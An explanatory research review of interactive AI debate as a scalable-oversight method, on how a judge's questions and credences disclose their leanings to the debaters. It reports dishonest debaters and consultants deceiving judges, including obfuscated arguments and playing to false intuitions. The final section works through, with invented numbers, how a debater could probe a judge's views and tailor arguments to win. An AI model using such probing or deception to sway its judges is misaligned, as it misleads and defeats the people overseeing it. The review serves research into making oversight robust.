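# Interactive AI debate and debaters who probe the judge's views

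## What is an interactive debate, and how does a judge's opinion show in it?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose answers a person cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or another AI system, picks an answer. In some versions the judge stays silent until the verdict. In others the judge asks questions or makes comments between rounds, which both debaters see. A judge who speaks can steer the argument towards whatever is still unclear. The debaters also learn something about what the judge thinks while they can still change their case.

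In AI research, *debate* can also mean a technique for getting better answers in which several models discuss a problem in turn and then take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes this from judge-mediated debate, in which the participants address a judge who must decide which claim is correct. This report covers only judge-mediated debate.

### The debate game

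*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the method as a game between two agents. Both see a question, and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A person reads the exchange and decides who won, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The reward is zero-sum, so one agent gains exactly what the other loses. Developers would train the agents by self-play, in which a system improves by competing against copies of itself, as the strongest Go programs did.

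In the running example, a user asks two agents where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali is warmer, so Bob seems to be winning until Alice points out that the user's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The user could not have listed every consideration for every destination, but can follow this one line of dispute to a point that is easy to judge. If both agents argue as well as possible, that line is evidence about all the others they could have pursued.

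Debate is meant to help developers train AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. People can demonstrate some tasks, and can recognise success in others that they cannot perform. For the hardest tasks they can do neither, because the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for them to notice. Researchers call the problem of supervising a system stronger than its overseer scalable oversight. If human raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training on their ratings produces a system that merely sounds truthful. Debate gives a second, equally capable system a reason to point out the flaw. OpenAI's 2018 announcement of the idea, *AI safety via debate*, compares debate to expert witnesses arguing before a jury.

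Debate depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If it holds, the best strategy for both agents is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat whether the claim holds as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting.

They support it with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. In the analogy, the judge is a fast algorithm H that answers yes or no to a question q. Alone, H can settle only questions in the class P. If a powerful agent can give H some evidence x to check, H can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), the class NP. If an opponent can then answer x with any objection y, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which means that some argument survives every objection. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the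 size of the question, H can settle anything in PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is a far larger class.

Suppose, for example, that Alice states how many primes there are up to some enormous number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test for primality. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) defines the judge's workload as the fewest bits of the transcript the judge must inspect to decide correctly, and finds that debate needs very few.

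In this theory, the judge, H, has limited power but makes no mistakes and holds no opinions. H reads the debate and sends nothing to the debaters before the verdict.

In a first experiment, Irving and colleagues used images of handwritten digits and a machine judge. The agents saw the whole image, and the judge saw only the pixels they chose to reveal. With six random pixels, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. With six pixels from a debate between an honest and a dishonest agent, accuracy rose to 88.9% if the dishonest agent had to name its false digit at the start. When it could change its false answer during the debate and won on any wrong guess by the judge, accuracy was 74.4%. The agents had full access to the judge and chose their moves by searching over its responses, so the result concerns adaptation to a judge the debaters already know, on a task with a right answer.

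The team also tried an informal game in which people argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and the debaters could talk to the judge. The honest player tended to win. OpenAI adds that the players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, because inventing a detailed lie is hard. Even in this early game, the judge's questions seemed to help the honest player.

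### Static debate, interactive debate and consultancy

In a static debate, the judge says nothing until the verdict. The debaters see the question, their own statements and each other's. In an interactive debate, the judge may also speak between rounds. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the judge could highlight sub-problems, ask for clarification and question either debater, and every participant could read the judge's statements for the rest of the debate.

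Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an assigned answer and the judge questions it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a worst case of ordinary training on human ratings. The consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, and the judge has to draw out the truth with nobody else there to contradict the consultant. The consultant's answers can also steer which questions the judge asks next, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes.

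Under the 2018 rules, Irving and colleagues meant each agent to choose its own answer, so that neither would have to lie. In most experiments, researchers instead assign the correct answer to one debater and an incorrect answer to the other, so that they can measure whether judges find the truth. They call the first the "honest debater" and the second the "dishonest debater". These terms don't apply to questions that have no correct answer.

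Michael and colleagues changed the original design in several ways, including by letting the judge speak. They say that one effect is that the debaters understand the judge's beliefs better, and they present this as an improvement. It probably is one for an honest debater, who can address the judge's actual misunderstanding, but the dishonest debater gets the same information.

### One question, debated twice

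In an invented case, a city has 1,000 doses of a medicine and 4,000 patients who need it. The debate is about whether the city should give the doses to younger patients first. Debater A argues that it should, and debater B argues for a lottery among patients in equal medical need.

In the static form, A opens by arguing that a dose that saves a patient of 30 will usually add more years of life than one that saves a patient of 80. B opens by arguing for equal treatment, and says that an age rule implies older residents' lives count for less. In the next round, A replies that a lottery will give some doses to patients who benefit little from them. B replies that age is a poor guide to benefit, since a healthy 80-year-old may gain more than a very sick 40-year-old. The judge reads the debate and chooses B. Each debater knew what its opponent had said when it wrote its rebuttal, but not how the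 judge had reacted.

In a second run of the debate, the openings are the same, but the judge speaks before the rebuttals. The judge asks A whether it is fair to put an 80-year-old woman at the back of the queue after she has paid into the health system for sixty years.

The question is a good one, because neither opening dealt with what people may have earned by past contributions, and the judge evidently thinks it could matter. Both debaters will now have to address it. But they also learn from the question that the judge is thinking about fairness more than total life-years, connects fairness with contribution, and has some sympathy for the woman. Instead of arguing from the numbers, as it had planned, A argues that the 80-year-old has already had the fifty years the 30-year-old stands to lose, so fairness over a whole life favours the young. A's position is the same, but its framing, the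 way it presents that position, has changed from benefit to fairness. B sets aside its point that age is a poor guide to benefit and talks about contributions.

The judge may well be better off, since the whole-life argument is serious and answers the question. But A may also have had a stronger case on life-years and dropped it because this judge would not care for it, in which case the judge will decide without having heard it. A reader can't tell from the transcript which of these happened.

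So far the judge has volunteered the information, but a debater could also seek it out. Suppose A had ended its opening by asking the judge whether length of life or equal treatment should count for more. That is a reasonable request for guidance, and A could also use the answer to decide which speech to write next. Probing means making a move in order to learn the judge's leaning from the response. The leaning can be the judge's current inclination towards one answer or the values and assumptions behind it. Because probing is defined by its purpose, it is hard for an observer to identify. The rules of interactive debate allow it, but no published experiment appears to have tested it in a debate.

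### How a leaning reaches the debaters

The judge in the example asked one question and gave away several things at once. The table separates the channels.

| What the judge does | What it reveals | What the judge gains by it |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the topic of a question | Which consideration the judge thinks could still decide the case, and perhaps which ones the judge has set aside | Argument and evidence on a point the judge cannot settle alone |
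| Chooses its wording | Values and assumptions: asking about patients "denied" a dose suggests different sympathies from asking about patients "waiting" for one | A precise question, which is harder to evade |
| Puts it to one debater | Whose case the judge doubts, or whose case the judge would accept if one gap were closed | An answer from the side that owes one |
| Comments on the debate | How the judge has understood the arguments, including any mistakes | Correction of a misreading before it reaches the verdict |
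| States a credence, such as 70% for answer B | How far the judge leans, and which round moved the judge | Fewer words spent on settled points, and a record of how the view developed |
| Continues or stops | A decision to continue suggests that the judge is still unsure | More argument when it is worth having, and time saved when it is not |

These signals give debaters different information. A credence shows exactly how far the judge leans, but not why. A question reveals much of what the judge cares about, but less about which way the judge leans, since a hard question to B may come from a judge who doubts B or from one who is about to side with B and wants to be sure. A debater learns more from both signals together than from either alone. The judge's decision to stop can only help a debater that meets the same judge again, because the episode is over by the time the debaters learn of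 it.

A credence is also easier to withhold than a question's purpose, since a judge cannot ask about past contributions without disclosing an interest in them. Irving and colleagues suggested asking for the judge's opinion after different statements to see whether a debate is settling or whether each new statement swings the judge to the other side. That check works just as well if the debaters never see the answers. Once they do see them, the credences become running feedback, which is anything the judge tells the debaters about their standing before the verdict.

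### A judge who discloses everything

In *LLM-judged policy debates*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes a format in which the judge states its view throughout the debate. Two debaters, apparently people, argue over a policy claim before a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The debaters and the judge each begin by publishing a position of perhaps 100 words, which might include a score from 0 to 100. Each debater then submits an analysis of up to about 2,000 words citing expert sources, and the judge responds with its own analysis of the submissions and a new position. There are three such rounds, and the judge's last position is the verdict. Before writing their final submissions, the debaters have read three statements of the judge's view, two of them with reasons.

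Hanson thinks language models repeat the conventional wisdom when asked about a policy, although they have also learned many expert findings that conflict with it, and that they don't take the conflict into account until somebody points it out. A debater who can see the judge's current position can tell which conventional belief to challenge. Hanson's aim is to make the verdict depend less on conventional wisdom and more on how the evidence bears on the claim, and he thinks three cycles should be enough.

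The same disclosure would also help a debater who only wanted to find out what moves the score. One reader objected in a comment on the post that language models may be too easy to manipulate, which would turn the contest into "a game of magic phrases". Hanson offers the process as a draft and reports no trials, so there is no evidence yet for his expectation or the reader's. He also suggests that the parties could agree beforehand on a framework for the analysis, such as economic efficiency, and prepare the judge to use it. That would settle part of the value question before the debate, and everyone would know the judge's values from the start.

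### Questions with no answer to check

In the cat-and-dog game, each player could reveal one pixel of the real image, which could contradict a false claim whatever the judge was inclined to believe. Rationing by age also involves facts, such as the number of patients and the years of life gained, but agreeing on all of them would still leave open whether years of life matter more than equal treatment. The judge settles that by how they weigh the two, so a debater who knows the judge's weighting knows most of what it needs to win.

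Irving and colleagues remark that one can easily believe debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They ask whether argument will move people away from moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which is called belief bias. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell describe debate as an amplifier. A biased judge who is willing to adjust when someone exposes the bias could end up with unbiased debates, but one who is happy to have the bias confirmed could end up with debates more biased than the judge. A debater's best strategy would then be to exploit the bias. Irving and Askell offer this as intuition and call for experiments with people.

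When a question has a checkable answer, researchers can tell whether judges were misled. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges with differing prior beliefs assessed factual claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy. The medicine question has no answer key, so if a judge ends up favouring the lottery after B has played on sympathy for the old, no accuracy score can show that anything went wrong. That makes judge hacking, which means winning through the judge's errors or biases instead of the merits of the case, hard even to define, let alone count.

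Some questions are about the judge, so secrecy is not always the remedy. In Irving and Askell's version of the holiday debate, one debater objects that Bali is too hot, and the other answers that the user prefers too hot to too cold. The user's taste is a premise of the argument, and debaters who knew nothing about it could not give good advice. Michael and colleagues argue more generally that when real users bring ambiguous questions, the right reading depends on their situation, values and goals, which the debaters must already know, infer from cues or ask about. They also warn that debaters might manipulate a judge into accepting a framing of the question that leads to an answer against the judge's own interests. In the medicine case, the judge is deciding for 4,000 other people, so it is much less obvious that the judge's sympathies should determine the answer.

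### Learning a leaning and knowing it beforehand

A debater may know a good deal about the judge before the debate starts. It may have a user profile or a record of earlier verdicts, and a debater trained with rewards for persuading many judges will have learned what judges of that kind tend to like. During the debate, it can also learn how this particular judge is responding to the current argument. A silent judge withholds only this last kind of information.

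Irving and colleagues considered debaters that remember earlier debates. They argued that memory would not change optimal play, because in a zero-sum game a debater does at least as well by treating each debate separately. This argument holds for debaters who already play perfectly against the judge, but a debater still uncertain about what the judge values could learn from past verdicts.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, studied the effect of prior knowledge about the judge on its own. They started with 300 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, and kept the 145 on which each of four language models kept its view when the question was reworded. Before a debate, they gave a model a description of the judge, written to clash with the model's view. For instance, one model that put duty above retribution was told that its judge was vindictive and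 inclined to vigilante justice. When asked which side they would like to defend, the models tended to choose the one that suited the judge.

The judge did not speak before the verdict, so the description was the models' only information about the judge. It was also false. The actual judge was another language model, instructed to stay objective, and it never took on the persona, so we cannot learn from the experiment whether siding with a judge's known views wins debates. With this neutral judge, the models were more persuasive when they defended the view they had held at the outset.

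## Does letting the judge take part make verdicts more accurate?

In the most direct comparison so far, Khan and colleagues found that human judges chose the correct answer equally often in static and interactive debates. This surprised them, because a judge who speaks can direct the debate to the main points of doubt. The judge can also repeat a question that a debater has avoided, or reveal a misreading in time for the debaters to correct it.

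The better-known results in favour of interactive debate come from comparisons with consultancy. Judges in those experiments could ask questions under both procedures, so the gap in accuracy reflects the presence of an opponent and doesn't measure what the judge's questions contributed.

### A misreading corrected

One debate that Michael and colleagues published in full shows what a judge's comments can do. Two people debated why Pashkov, a Russian agent in a spy story the judge had not read, sold small arms to some Cubans. Debater A argued, correctly, that he wanted the Cubans as scapegoats for a plan of his own. Debater B argued that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

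The judge started at 50% for each answer and moved to 70% for B after the opening statements because, the judge said, A's evidence did not mention arms. A had in fact quoted a line about a cache of small arms and ammunition, and pointed this out with some irritation. The judge apologised and moved to 60% for A. The judge had also asked B to quote a particular passage of the story in full. B quoted other passages instead. When the judge asked again, B quoted part of the passage, citing the limit on quotations.

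In the same comment as the apology, the judge told A that it would win if the arms sale was part of a scheme to frame the Cubans. A replied with a passage in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. The judge finished at 99% for A.

The judge's comments corrected a misreading and got a reluctant debater to answer. But in making them, the judge also told A what argument would win. That did no harm here, because A was the honest debater and the story contained the passage A needed. Software marked which quotations came word for word from the story, so a dishonest debater with the same hint would still have had to find real text that fitted it. In the medicine debate, which is about values, a debater could satisfy such a hint with well-chosen words alone.

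The researchers picked this transcript because it was interesting, so we can't tell from it how often comments help. They also ran a consultancy on the same question, in which the consultant argued for the wrong answer. The judge could ask questions there too, but answered incorrectly.

### Earlier debates with a silent judge

In two earlier sets of human experiments, the judge and debaters did not interact, and neither set went especially well. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported on debates at OpenAI, mostly about physics questions with counterintuitive answers. Michael and colleagues say the debates had an explicit recursive structure, meant to save the judge effort, but the debaters had no source to quote from. The debates ran into trouble because a dishonest debater could build a long argument out of many small steps, which Barnes and Christiano called an obfuscated argument.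 Both debaters would know that the conclusion was false, but neither could say with confidence which step was wrong.

Letting the judge speak probably would not have solved this. The judge would naturally ask which step of the argument fails, and the honest debater doesn't know. Questions help only when at least one debater can answer them and the judge can tell a good answer from a bad one.

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues published two studies of debates on reading-comprehension questions: *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* and *Two-turn debate doesn't help humans answer hard reading comprehension questions*. The judges could look at the passage themselves for 90 seconds, and adding the debaters' arguments did not make their answers significantly more accurate.

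Michael and colleagues got better results a year later with questions from the same collection, and they listed the judge's participation as one of three possible reasons. The second was that their debates could always go on for another round, so a debater who lied had to expect a reply. The third was that their judges saw none of the story except what the debaters quoted, so they had to rely on the debate. Later work by Khan and colleagues is evidence against participation explaining much of the improvement, because their judges also did well in static debates. People reached 88% accuracy in debates, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers.

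### Debates between people, with a judge who comments

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people at New York University, twelve of them undergraduates from its debate team, to take turns as debaters and judges between February and August 2023. The questions were about science-fiction stories averaging roughly 28,000 characters. The researchers chose questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the text but that readers with unlimited time got right.

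The judge spoke first, giving a credence for each answer and any initial thoughts. The debaters then wrote their opening statements without seeing each other's. After that, the judge, debater A and debater B took turns until the judge chose to stop. Speeches were limited to 750 characters, of which debaters could use up to 250 for quotations. On every turn, the judge showed both debaters written comments and an updated credence, and it is hard to design a debate in which the judge discloses much more.

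The team ranked the judges on a leaderboard by this score:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the judge's final credence in the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops at once with 50% for each answer scores −1. Before the deduction for length, a judge who finishes at 90% for the correct answer scores about −0.15, and one who finishes at 90% for the wrong answer scores about −3.3, so the rule penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The deduction is only 0.05 a round, so a judge at 90% should continue if another round is likely to raise their confidence, with good reason, by two percentage points.

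A debater's score was log₂ of the judge's final credence in that debater's answer. A debater gains one point by raising the credence from 10% to 20%, but only 0.17 by raising it from 80% to 90%. A debater who can see the credence therefore knows how many points they can still gain, and one who is losing badly has a strong incentive to create some doubt, even without hope of winning.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Chance would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time (p = 0.04). After the researchers allowed for differences between individual judges, p was 0.0487, just under the conventional limit of 0.05. The debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4 for consultancies, and revealed less of the story. The team started the consultancies only in June, so the mix of participants differed slightly.

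The result looks less impressive under the rule used to score the judges. The average score was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. A judge who answered 50% without hearing any arguments would have scored −1. Human debate was the only arrangement in the study that beat this, and only by a small margin, because penalties for long sessions and confident mistakes offset much of the benefit of greater accuracy.

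The researchers also tried GPT-4 as the debater and the consultant, with human judges. Accuracy did not differ detectably between debate (78%) and consultancy (80%). The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to engage directly with the judge's comments, as the debaters in its examples did. Even so, judges rated it well below the human debaters at answering its opponent's arguments, and about a third of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations.

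The judge could speak in all of these arrangements, so evidence about participation has to come from the pilot stage, when the team tried debates in which the judge said nothing and the debaters took turns until both agreed to end. These debates went badly. Debaters couldn't tell whether they had answered a point to the judge's satisfaction, and an opponent could bait them into arguing it again. Judges were left with basic confusions. The honest debater often agreed to stop too early because they overestimated how clear the case was to someone who had not read the story.

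Those observations are the study's best support for letting the judge take part, and they are plausible. But they come from informal trials in which the researchers themselves took part, and the paper gives no accuracy figures for them. Between the pilot and the final design, the judge also gained both the right to speak and the right to decide when the debate ended. A judge who could extend the debate but not speak might have prevented some of the early endings.

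### Credences that nobody scores

The scoring rule counts only the judge's final credence, and this gap matters if debaters can exploit what they learn. Michael and colleagues confirm in an appendix to their paper that they did not score the earlier credences, but add that the judge has no reason to misreport them.

The rule also gives the judge no direct reason to report credences truthfully before the last one. Suppose a judge privately gives answer A 80%, tells the debaters 50%, and continues the debate. The false report doesn't directly affect the judge's score, which depends only on the last credence and the number of rounds. It may hurt the judge indirectly if the debaters then spend a round on something the judge considers settled, but it may also help if it stops a debater from tailoring the next speech to the judge's real view.

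There is no sign that the judges disguised their views. When their credences were below 90%, judges in human debates tended to be right more often than those credences implied. Judges would produce that pattern if they deliberately reported credences closer to 50% than their real ones, but also if they were just being cautious.

The judge's comments often gave away their leaning anyway. When Khan and colleagues later used these debates to train an AI judge, they deleted the judge's last comment from each transcript because judges often wrote "I'm leaning towards A", which would have biased the training towards the correct answer. When GPT-4-Turbo judged transcripts from their own human trials, its confidence matched its accuracy better in interactive debates, and they suspected this was because it could read the human judge's messages. If a model can detect a judge's leaning from a transcript,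 a debater presumably can too.

### Verdicts that came too soon

Michael and colleagues read every debate in which the judge chose wrongly and labelled what had gone wrong, sometimes giving one debate several labels. In 33% of these debates, the judge had ended the debate too early: 25% ended after a single round, and 8% ended right after the judge changed their mind about which answer was better.

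In either case the debaters had no chance to answer the reasoning that produced the verdict. After one round, neither debater has replied to the other, so a lie in an opening statement goes unchallenged. After a sudden change of mind, the judge has a new reason for preferring one answer but has not told anyone what it is. If that reason rests on a misreading, like the judge's belief that A's evidence did not mention arms, the debaters cannot correct it before the verdict. If the judge in the spy debate had stopped at 70% for B, the verdict would have been one of these mistakes.

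The reported percentages fit a total of only 24 mistaken debates, so 33% means eight, of which six ended after one round and two after a change of mind. We would also need to know how often judges who stopped this early were right. If many easy debates ended correctly after one round, stopping early may be less dangerous than it looks from this figure.

To prevent hasty verdicts, the researchers propose making the judge wait at least one more round after the opening statements or a change of mind before deciding. This would let the debaters test the judge's latest reasoning. But both debaters would also learn that the judge had just changed sides, and could still act on that information.

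In 38% of the mistakes, the judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater. Another label, that the dishonest debater "plays to judge's false intuition", was applied to 29%, or about seven debates. This is the study's closest evidence of a debater exploiting a judge's leaning, but it doesn't show how the debater knew about the intuition, which may have been obvious from the question or come out in the judge's comments.

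After each session, the participants also rated from 1 to 5 how well each debater had adapted to the judge's concerns. Comparing the ratings of honest and dishonest debaters, in debates the judge got right and in those the judge got wrong, would be an easy first check for exploitation.

### The same debates with and without the judge's comments

Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with GPT-4-Turbo and varied whether the judge could take part. They used hard questions from the same collection of stories. Twenty-one paid judges each answered 47 questions, divided among static debate, interactive debate and two forms of consultancy. Each judge saw a question only once, and different judges saw it under different procedures.

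Every debate lasted three rounds, so in the interactive version the judge could comment twice. The researchers chose a fixed length partly because judges in the earlier study had stopped too soon. Judges typed their comments into a text box and gave a numerical confidence only with the verdict, so during the debate the debaters didn't know how confident the judge was unless the judge volunteered it. Each debater had about 100 words a round, with a limit of 150, and the system marked quotations as verified or unverified.

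In both static and interactive debates, the system generated sixteen versions of each speech, and a second model, with instructions much like a judge's, picked the most persuasive. So even static debaters' speeches were adapted to a kind of judge. Interaction gave the debaters information about the particular person judging.

Accuracy was the same in static and interactive debate. Judges were wrong in 12% of debates across both formats, compared with 22% of consultancies. The researchers judged that in 67% of the mistaken debates, the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly, often missing a line in the story that would have settled the matter. This may explain why judges' questions made so little difference, since a judge who has not read the story cannot ask for a line they do not know exists. The honest debater failed to address the judge's question in only 5% of the mistaken debates,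 or about three.

In a survey during the preparatory rounds, 13 of 16 judges said they relied mostly on quotations when deciding. If the verdict depends on which passages the debaters find, judges' comments that improve the surrounding argument may not change it. Answering comments also leaves less room for other points. A debater with 150 words who uses 60 to answer the judge has 90 left for everything else, and the judge may have asked about something unimportant. The opponent's rebuttals may already serve much of the purpose of the judge's questions, since a debater who knows the story is better placed to spot an omission than a judge who does not.

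Another possibility, which matters more for the risk of exploitation, is that the judge's comments helped the honest debater in some debates and the dishonest debater in about as many others. Average accuracy would then stay the same even though the comments changed many verdicts. To find out, researchers would have to look at which verdicts changed, for example by running many debates on one question from the same opening statements, with and without the judge's comments.

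### How large a difference could the study have missed?

Equal accuracy in a sample does not prove that participation has no effect. The test phase produced 953 judgements across four procedures. Each judge made roughly the same number under each procedure, so there were about 238 judgements each for static and interactive debates.

A standard formula gives the number of judgements needed in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two accuracies, p₁ and p₂, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm:

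n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and the 80% power. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the accuracies, so halving that difference roughly quadruples the number of judgements needed.

| Accuracy with a silent judge | Accuracy with a speaking judge | Judgements needed in each group |
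|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85% | about 900 |
| 88% | 90% | about 3,800 |
| 88% | 93% | about 540 |
| 88% | 95% | about 250 |
| 88% | 83% | about 770 |
| 88% | 78% | about 220 |

With 238 judgements in each group and a starting accuracy of 88%, the study had a good chance of detecting a gain of about 7 percentage points or a loss of about 9 or 10, but it could easily have missed anything smaller. The 95% confidence interval around an observed difference of zero runs from about −6 points to +6. The result is therefore compatible with a gain of 5 points, which would remove two fifths of all the mistakes, or a loss of 5 points, which would be serious.

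These figures assume that the judgements were independent, but the same people and questions recur. The researchers spread judges and questions over all the procedures, which should make the comparison fairer and perhaps more sensitive than the formula implies. However, 21 judges is a small sample if some ask much better questions than others.

The judges' comments did not measurably improve accuracy, although there was room for improvement. When Khan and colleagues pooled the verdicts of several judges on the same question, accuracy in debates rose to between 95% and 98%. People who had read the stories scored 89% on hard questions of this type, but Khan and colleagues regard that as a minimum for the clearer questions they selected.

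### AI judges did worse with interaction

With AI systems as judges, Khan and colleagues could use 400 questions. Here interaction lowered accuracy, for every model they tried as the judge.

The result is hard to apply to a judge that asks its own questions, because GPT-4-Turbo wrote the questions in all the interactive debates. Several different models then read the transcripts and gave verdicts, so most of the judges had not chosen which points to clarify. If a judge already understood a point, a question about it would not have helped, and the debaters would have used up words answering it.

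AI judges were most accurate in debates after one or two rounds, and weaker models became clearly less accurate as the debate went on. In consultancy, by contrast, accuracy rose with each further round of questions and answers. Khan and colleagues suggest that the questions made the judge less inclined to go along with the consultant. That would fit the idea that questions help most when nobody else is there to object.

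A judge's questions are a weak defence against a dishonest consultant. When human judges went wrong in consultancies, the most common reason, in 74% of cases, was that they could not get the key evidence out of a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues found that dishonest human consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time. In feedback sessions, their participants worked out that judges could describe their own case for the other answer and challenge the consultant to disprove it, which sometimes exposed a lie. They also noted that a dishonest consultant benefits from seeming to do what the judge wants, and warned judges not to believe someone merely for engaging with them. Both sides were learning to use the conversation, though this was in consultancy, where the consultant had no opponent.

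### Judges with something to reveal

In these experiments, the debaters had very little to discover about the judge's views at the start. Michael and colleagues report that the judge's opening credence was between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates, and between 35% and 65% in 97%. The questions were about events in fictional stories, such as why a spy sold guns to Cubans, and few people have prior views about those. Judges did form leanings during the debate, and debaters could respond to them, but these leanings were about what had happened in a story, and a quotation could overturn them. Michael and colleagues say that they did not test debate with judges who hold strong views, and that results might differ for political or ethical questions. Khan and colleagues used the same kind of stories, so their result has the same limitation.

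*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* examines a more relevant case. The researchers chose 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics from 650 candidates, and asked them to judge claims such as that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim for three rounds with access to relevant sources, and the judge had a turn in each round to ask questions or raise problems. Before the debate, judges recorded an answer and their confidence in it.

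Debate helped both groups almost equally, raising accuracy from 64.2% to 71.1% for mainstream judges and from 62.0% to 69.0% for sceptics. In consultancy, mainstream judges' accuracy fell from 63.4% to about 56%, while sceptics' rose from 59.3% to 64.3%. Mainstream judges were therefore about 15 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics the gap was under 5 points, which could be due to chance.

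Being able to ask questions did not protect judges from a single misleading consultant. In 140 consultancies, the judge began with the correct answer and the consultant argued against it. Only 49% of those judges still had the correct answer at the end, and among mainstream judges the figure was under 40%.

The debaters had no profile of the human judges, but they could learn something from the judges' questions, since a sceptic and a believer are likely to ask different things about a vaccine. The published analysis gives little sign that the debaters changed their approach in response. Two AI models rated the transcripts for persuasion strategies and found that debaters relied on conflicting evidence in 67% of cases with both groups of judges, and rarely built rapport or appealed to empathy. The analysis may have missed finer adaptation, because categories this broad would not detect a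 debater who used the same strategy but different evidence for a sceptic.

In the tests with AI judges, the researchers gave GPT-4o personas that copied the human judges' demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs. They then directly varied whether the debaters knew the persona and could adapt to it. Accuracy was 78.5% when the debaters knew and 77.3% when they didn't. The paper concludes that debate works best when the debaters know about the judge, but a 1.2-point gap is too small to support that. It is safer to conclude that telling both debaters about the judge did not visibly reduce accuracy on factual questions with sources to cite. A model playing a sceptic may also be easier to correct than a human sceptic.

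Real judges with firm views did not easily change their minds. Among those who began with more than 70% confidence in a wrong answer, a third had the correct answer after a debate, compared with 42% after a consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance. The study had no static debates, so all of these judges could ask questions. We don't know whether asking questions helped some of them abandon a mistaken belief or showed the dishonest debater which belief to reinforce.

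## How could a debater find out what the judge thinks and use it before the verdict?

A debater can learn from a judge's question which belief to reinforce only if it can tell what kind of judge it faces while it still has speeches left. The debater starts by assuming that the judge is one of several kinds, then makes a move to which those kinds would respond differently. It uses the response to update its estimate of which kind of judge it faces and chooses its next argument to suit. There are no published tests of this process in debate, so an account of it has to rest on worked examples with invented numbers, economic theory, and studies of persuasion by a single speaker.

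Programs that persuade people have worked roughly this way for some time. *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg, 2021) describes one that models the listener's beliefs and concerns, simulates how the conversation might continue, and chooses the move with the best prospects. In the paper's example, a health adviser talks to a student who won't join a programme to give up smoking and won't explain why. The student may fear becoming anxious and losing weight, or snacking more and gaining it. Each fear needs a different reply, so the adviser has to guess from the conversation so far which one the student has. In a trial with human participants, the program was more persuasive than a version that ignored beliefs and concerns.

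### Three ways to draw out a response

Suppose a debate is about whether a city should ban private cars from its centre, and debater A argues for the ban. A can appeal to fairness, because households too poor to own a car breathe the fumes of those who drive. It can also appeal to liberty, because children and old people could get around on their own if there were no traffic. A doesn't know which appeal this judge would find more convincing.

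A could ask the judge directly. It might end its opening by asking whether it matters more who bears the burden of traffic or who is free to use the street. This leading question should get a clear answer, but its purpose is fairly easy to see.

A could instead include both framings in the opening, one paragraph each, and wait to see which one the judge takes up. This would look like ordinary thoroughness, which it may be.

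Or A could concede something small, for instance that the ban will restrict people who like to drive. A judge who values liberty is more likely to pursue the point. But the opponent can use the concession too.

Bayes' rule tells A how far to revise its estimate after any of these moves. Write L for a liberty-minded judge and F for a fairness-minded one:

P(L | response) ÷ P(F | response) = [P(response | L) ÷ P(response | F)] × [P(L) ÷ P(F)]

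The last term is the odds, before the response, that the judge is liberty-minded. The term in square brackets before it is how many times more likely a liberty-minded judge was than a fairness-minded one to respond that way. Suppose A starts with even odds, and a liberty-minded judge would follow up the concession 70% of the time and a fairness-minded judge 20% of the time. If the judge follows it up, the odds become 7 to 2, so A should be 78% confident that the judge is liberty-minded. If the judge ignores it, A still learns something, because the odds become 3 to 8 and A should be 73% confident that the judge is fairness-minded.

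A has to make a move that different judges would respond to differently. If A asked whether the judge cared about fairness, nearly every judge would say yes, and A would learn almost nothing.

### What the information is worth

To illustrate how much A could gain, suppose fairness-minded and liberty-minded judges are equally likely, and A wins 60% of the time when its framing matches the judge and 30% when it doesn't. Without any information about the judge, A's framing matches half the time, so A wins half of 60% plus half of 30%, which is 45%.

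Now suppose that the judge asks a question before A has to choose, and that the question identifies the judge's type correctly with probability q. A uses the framing that the question suggests, so its chance of winning is:

0.6q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.3q

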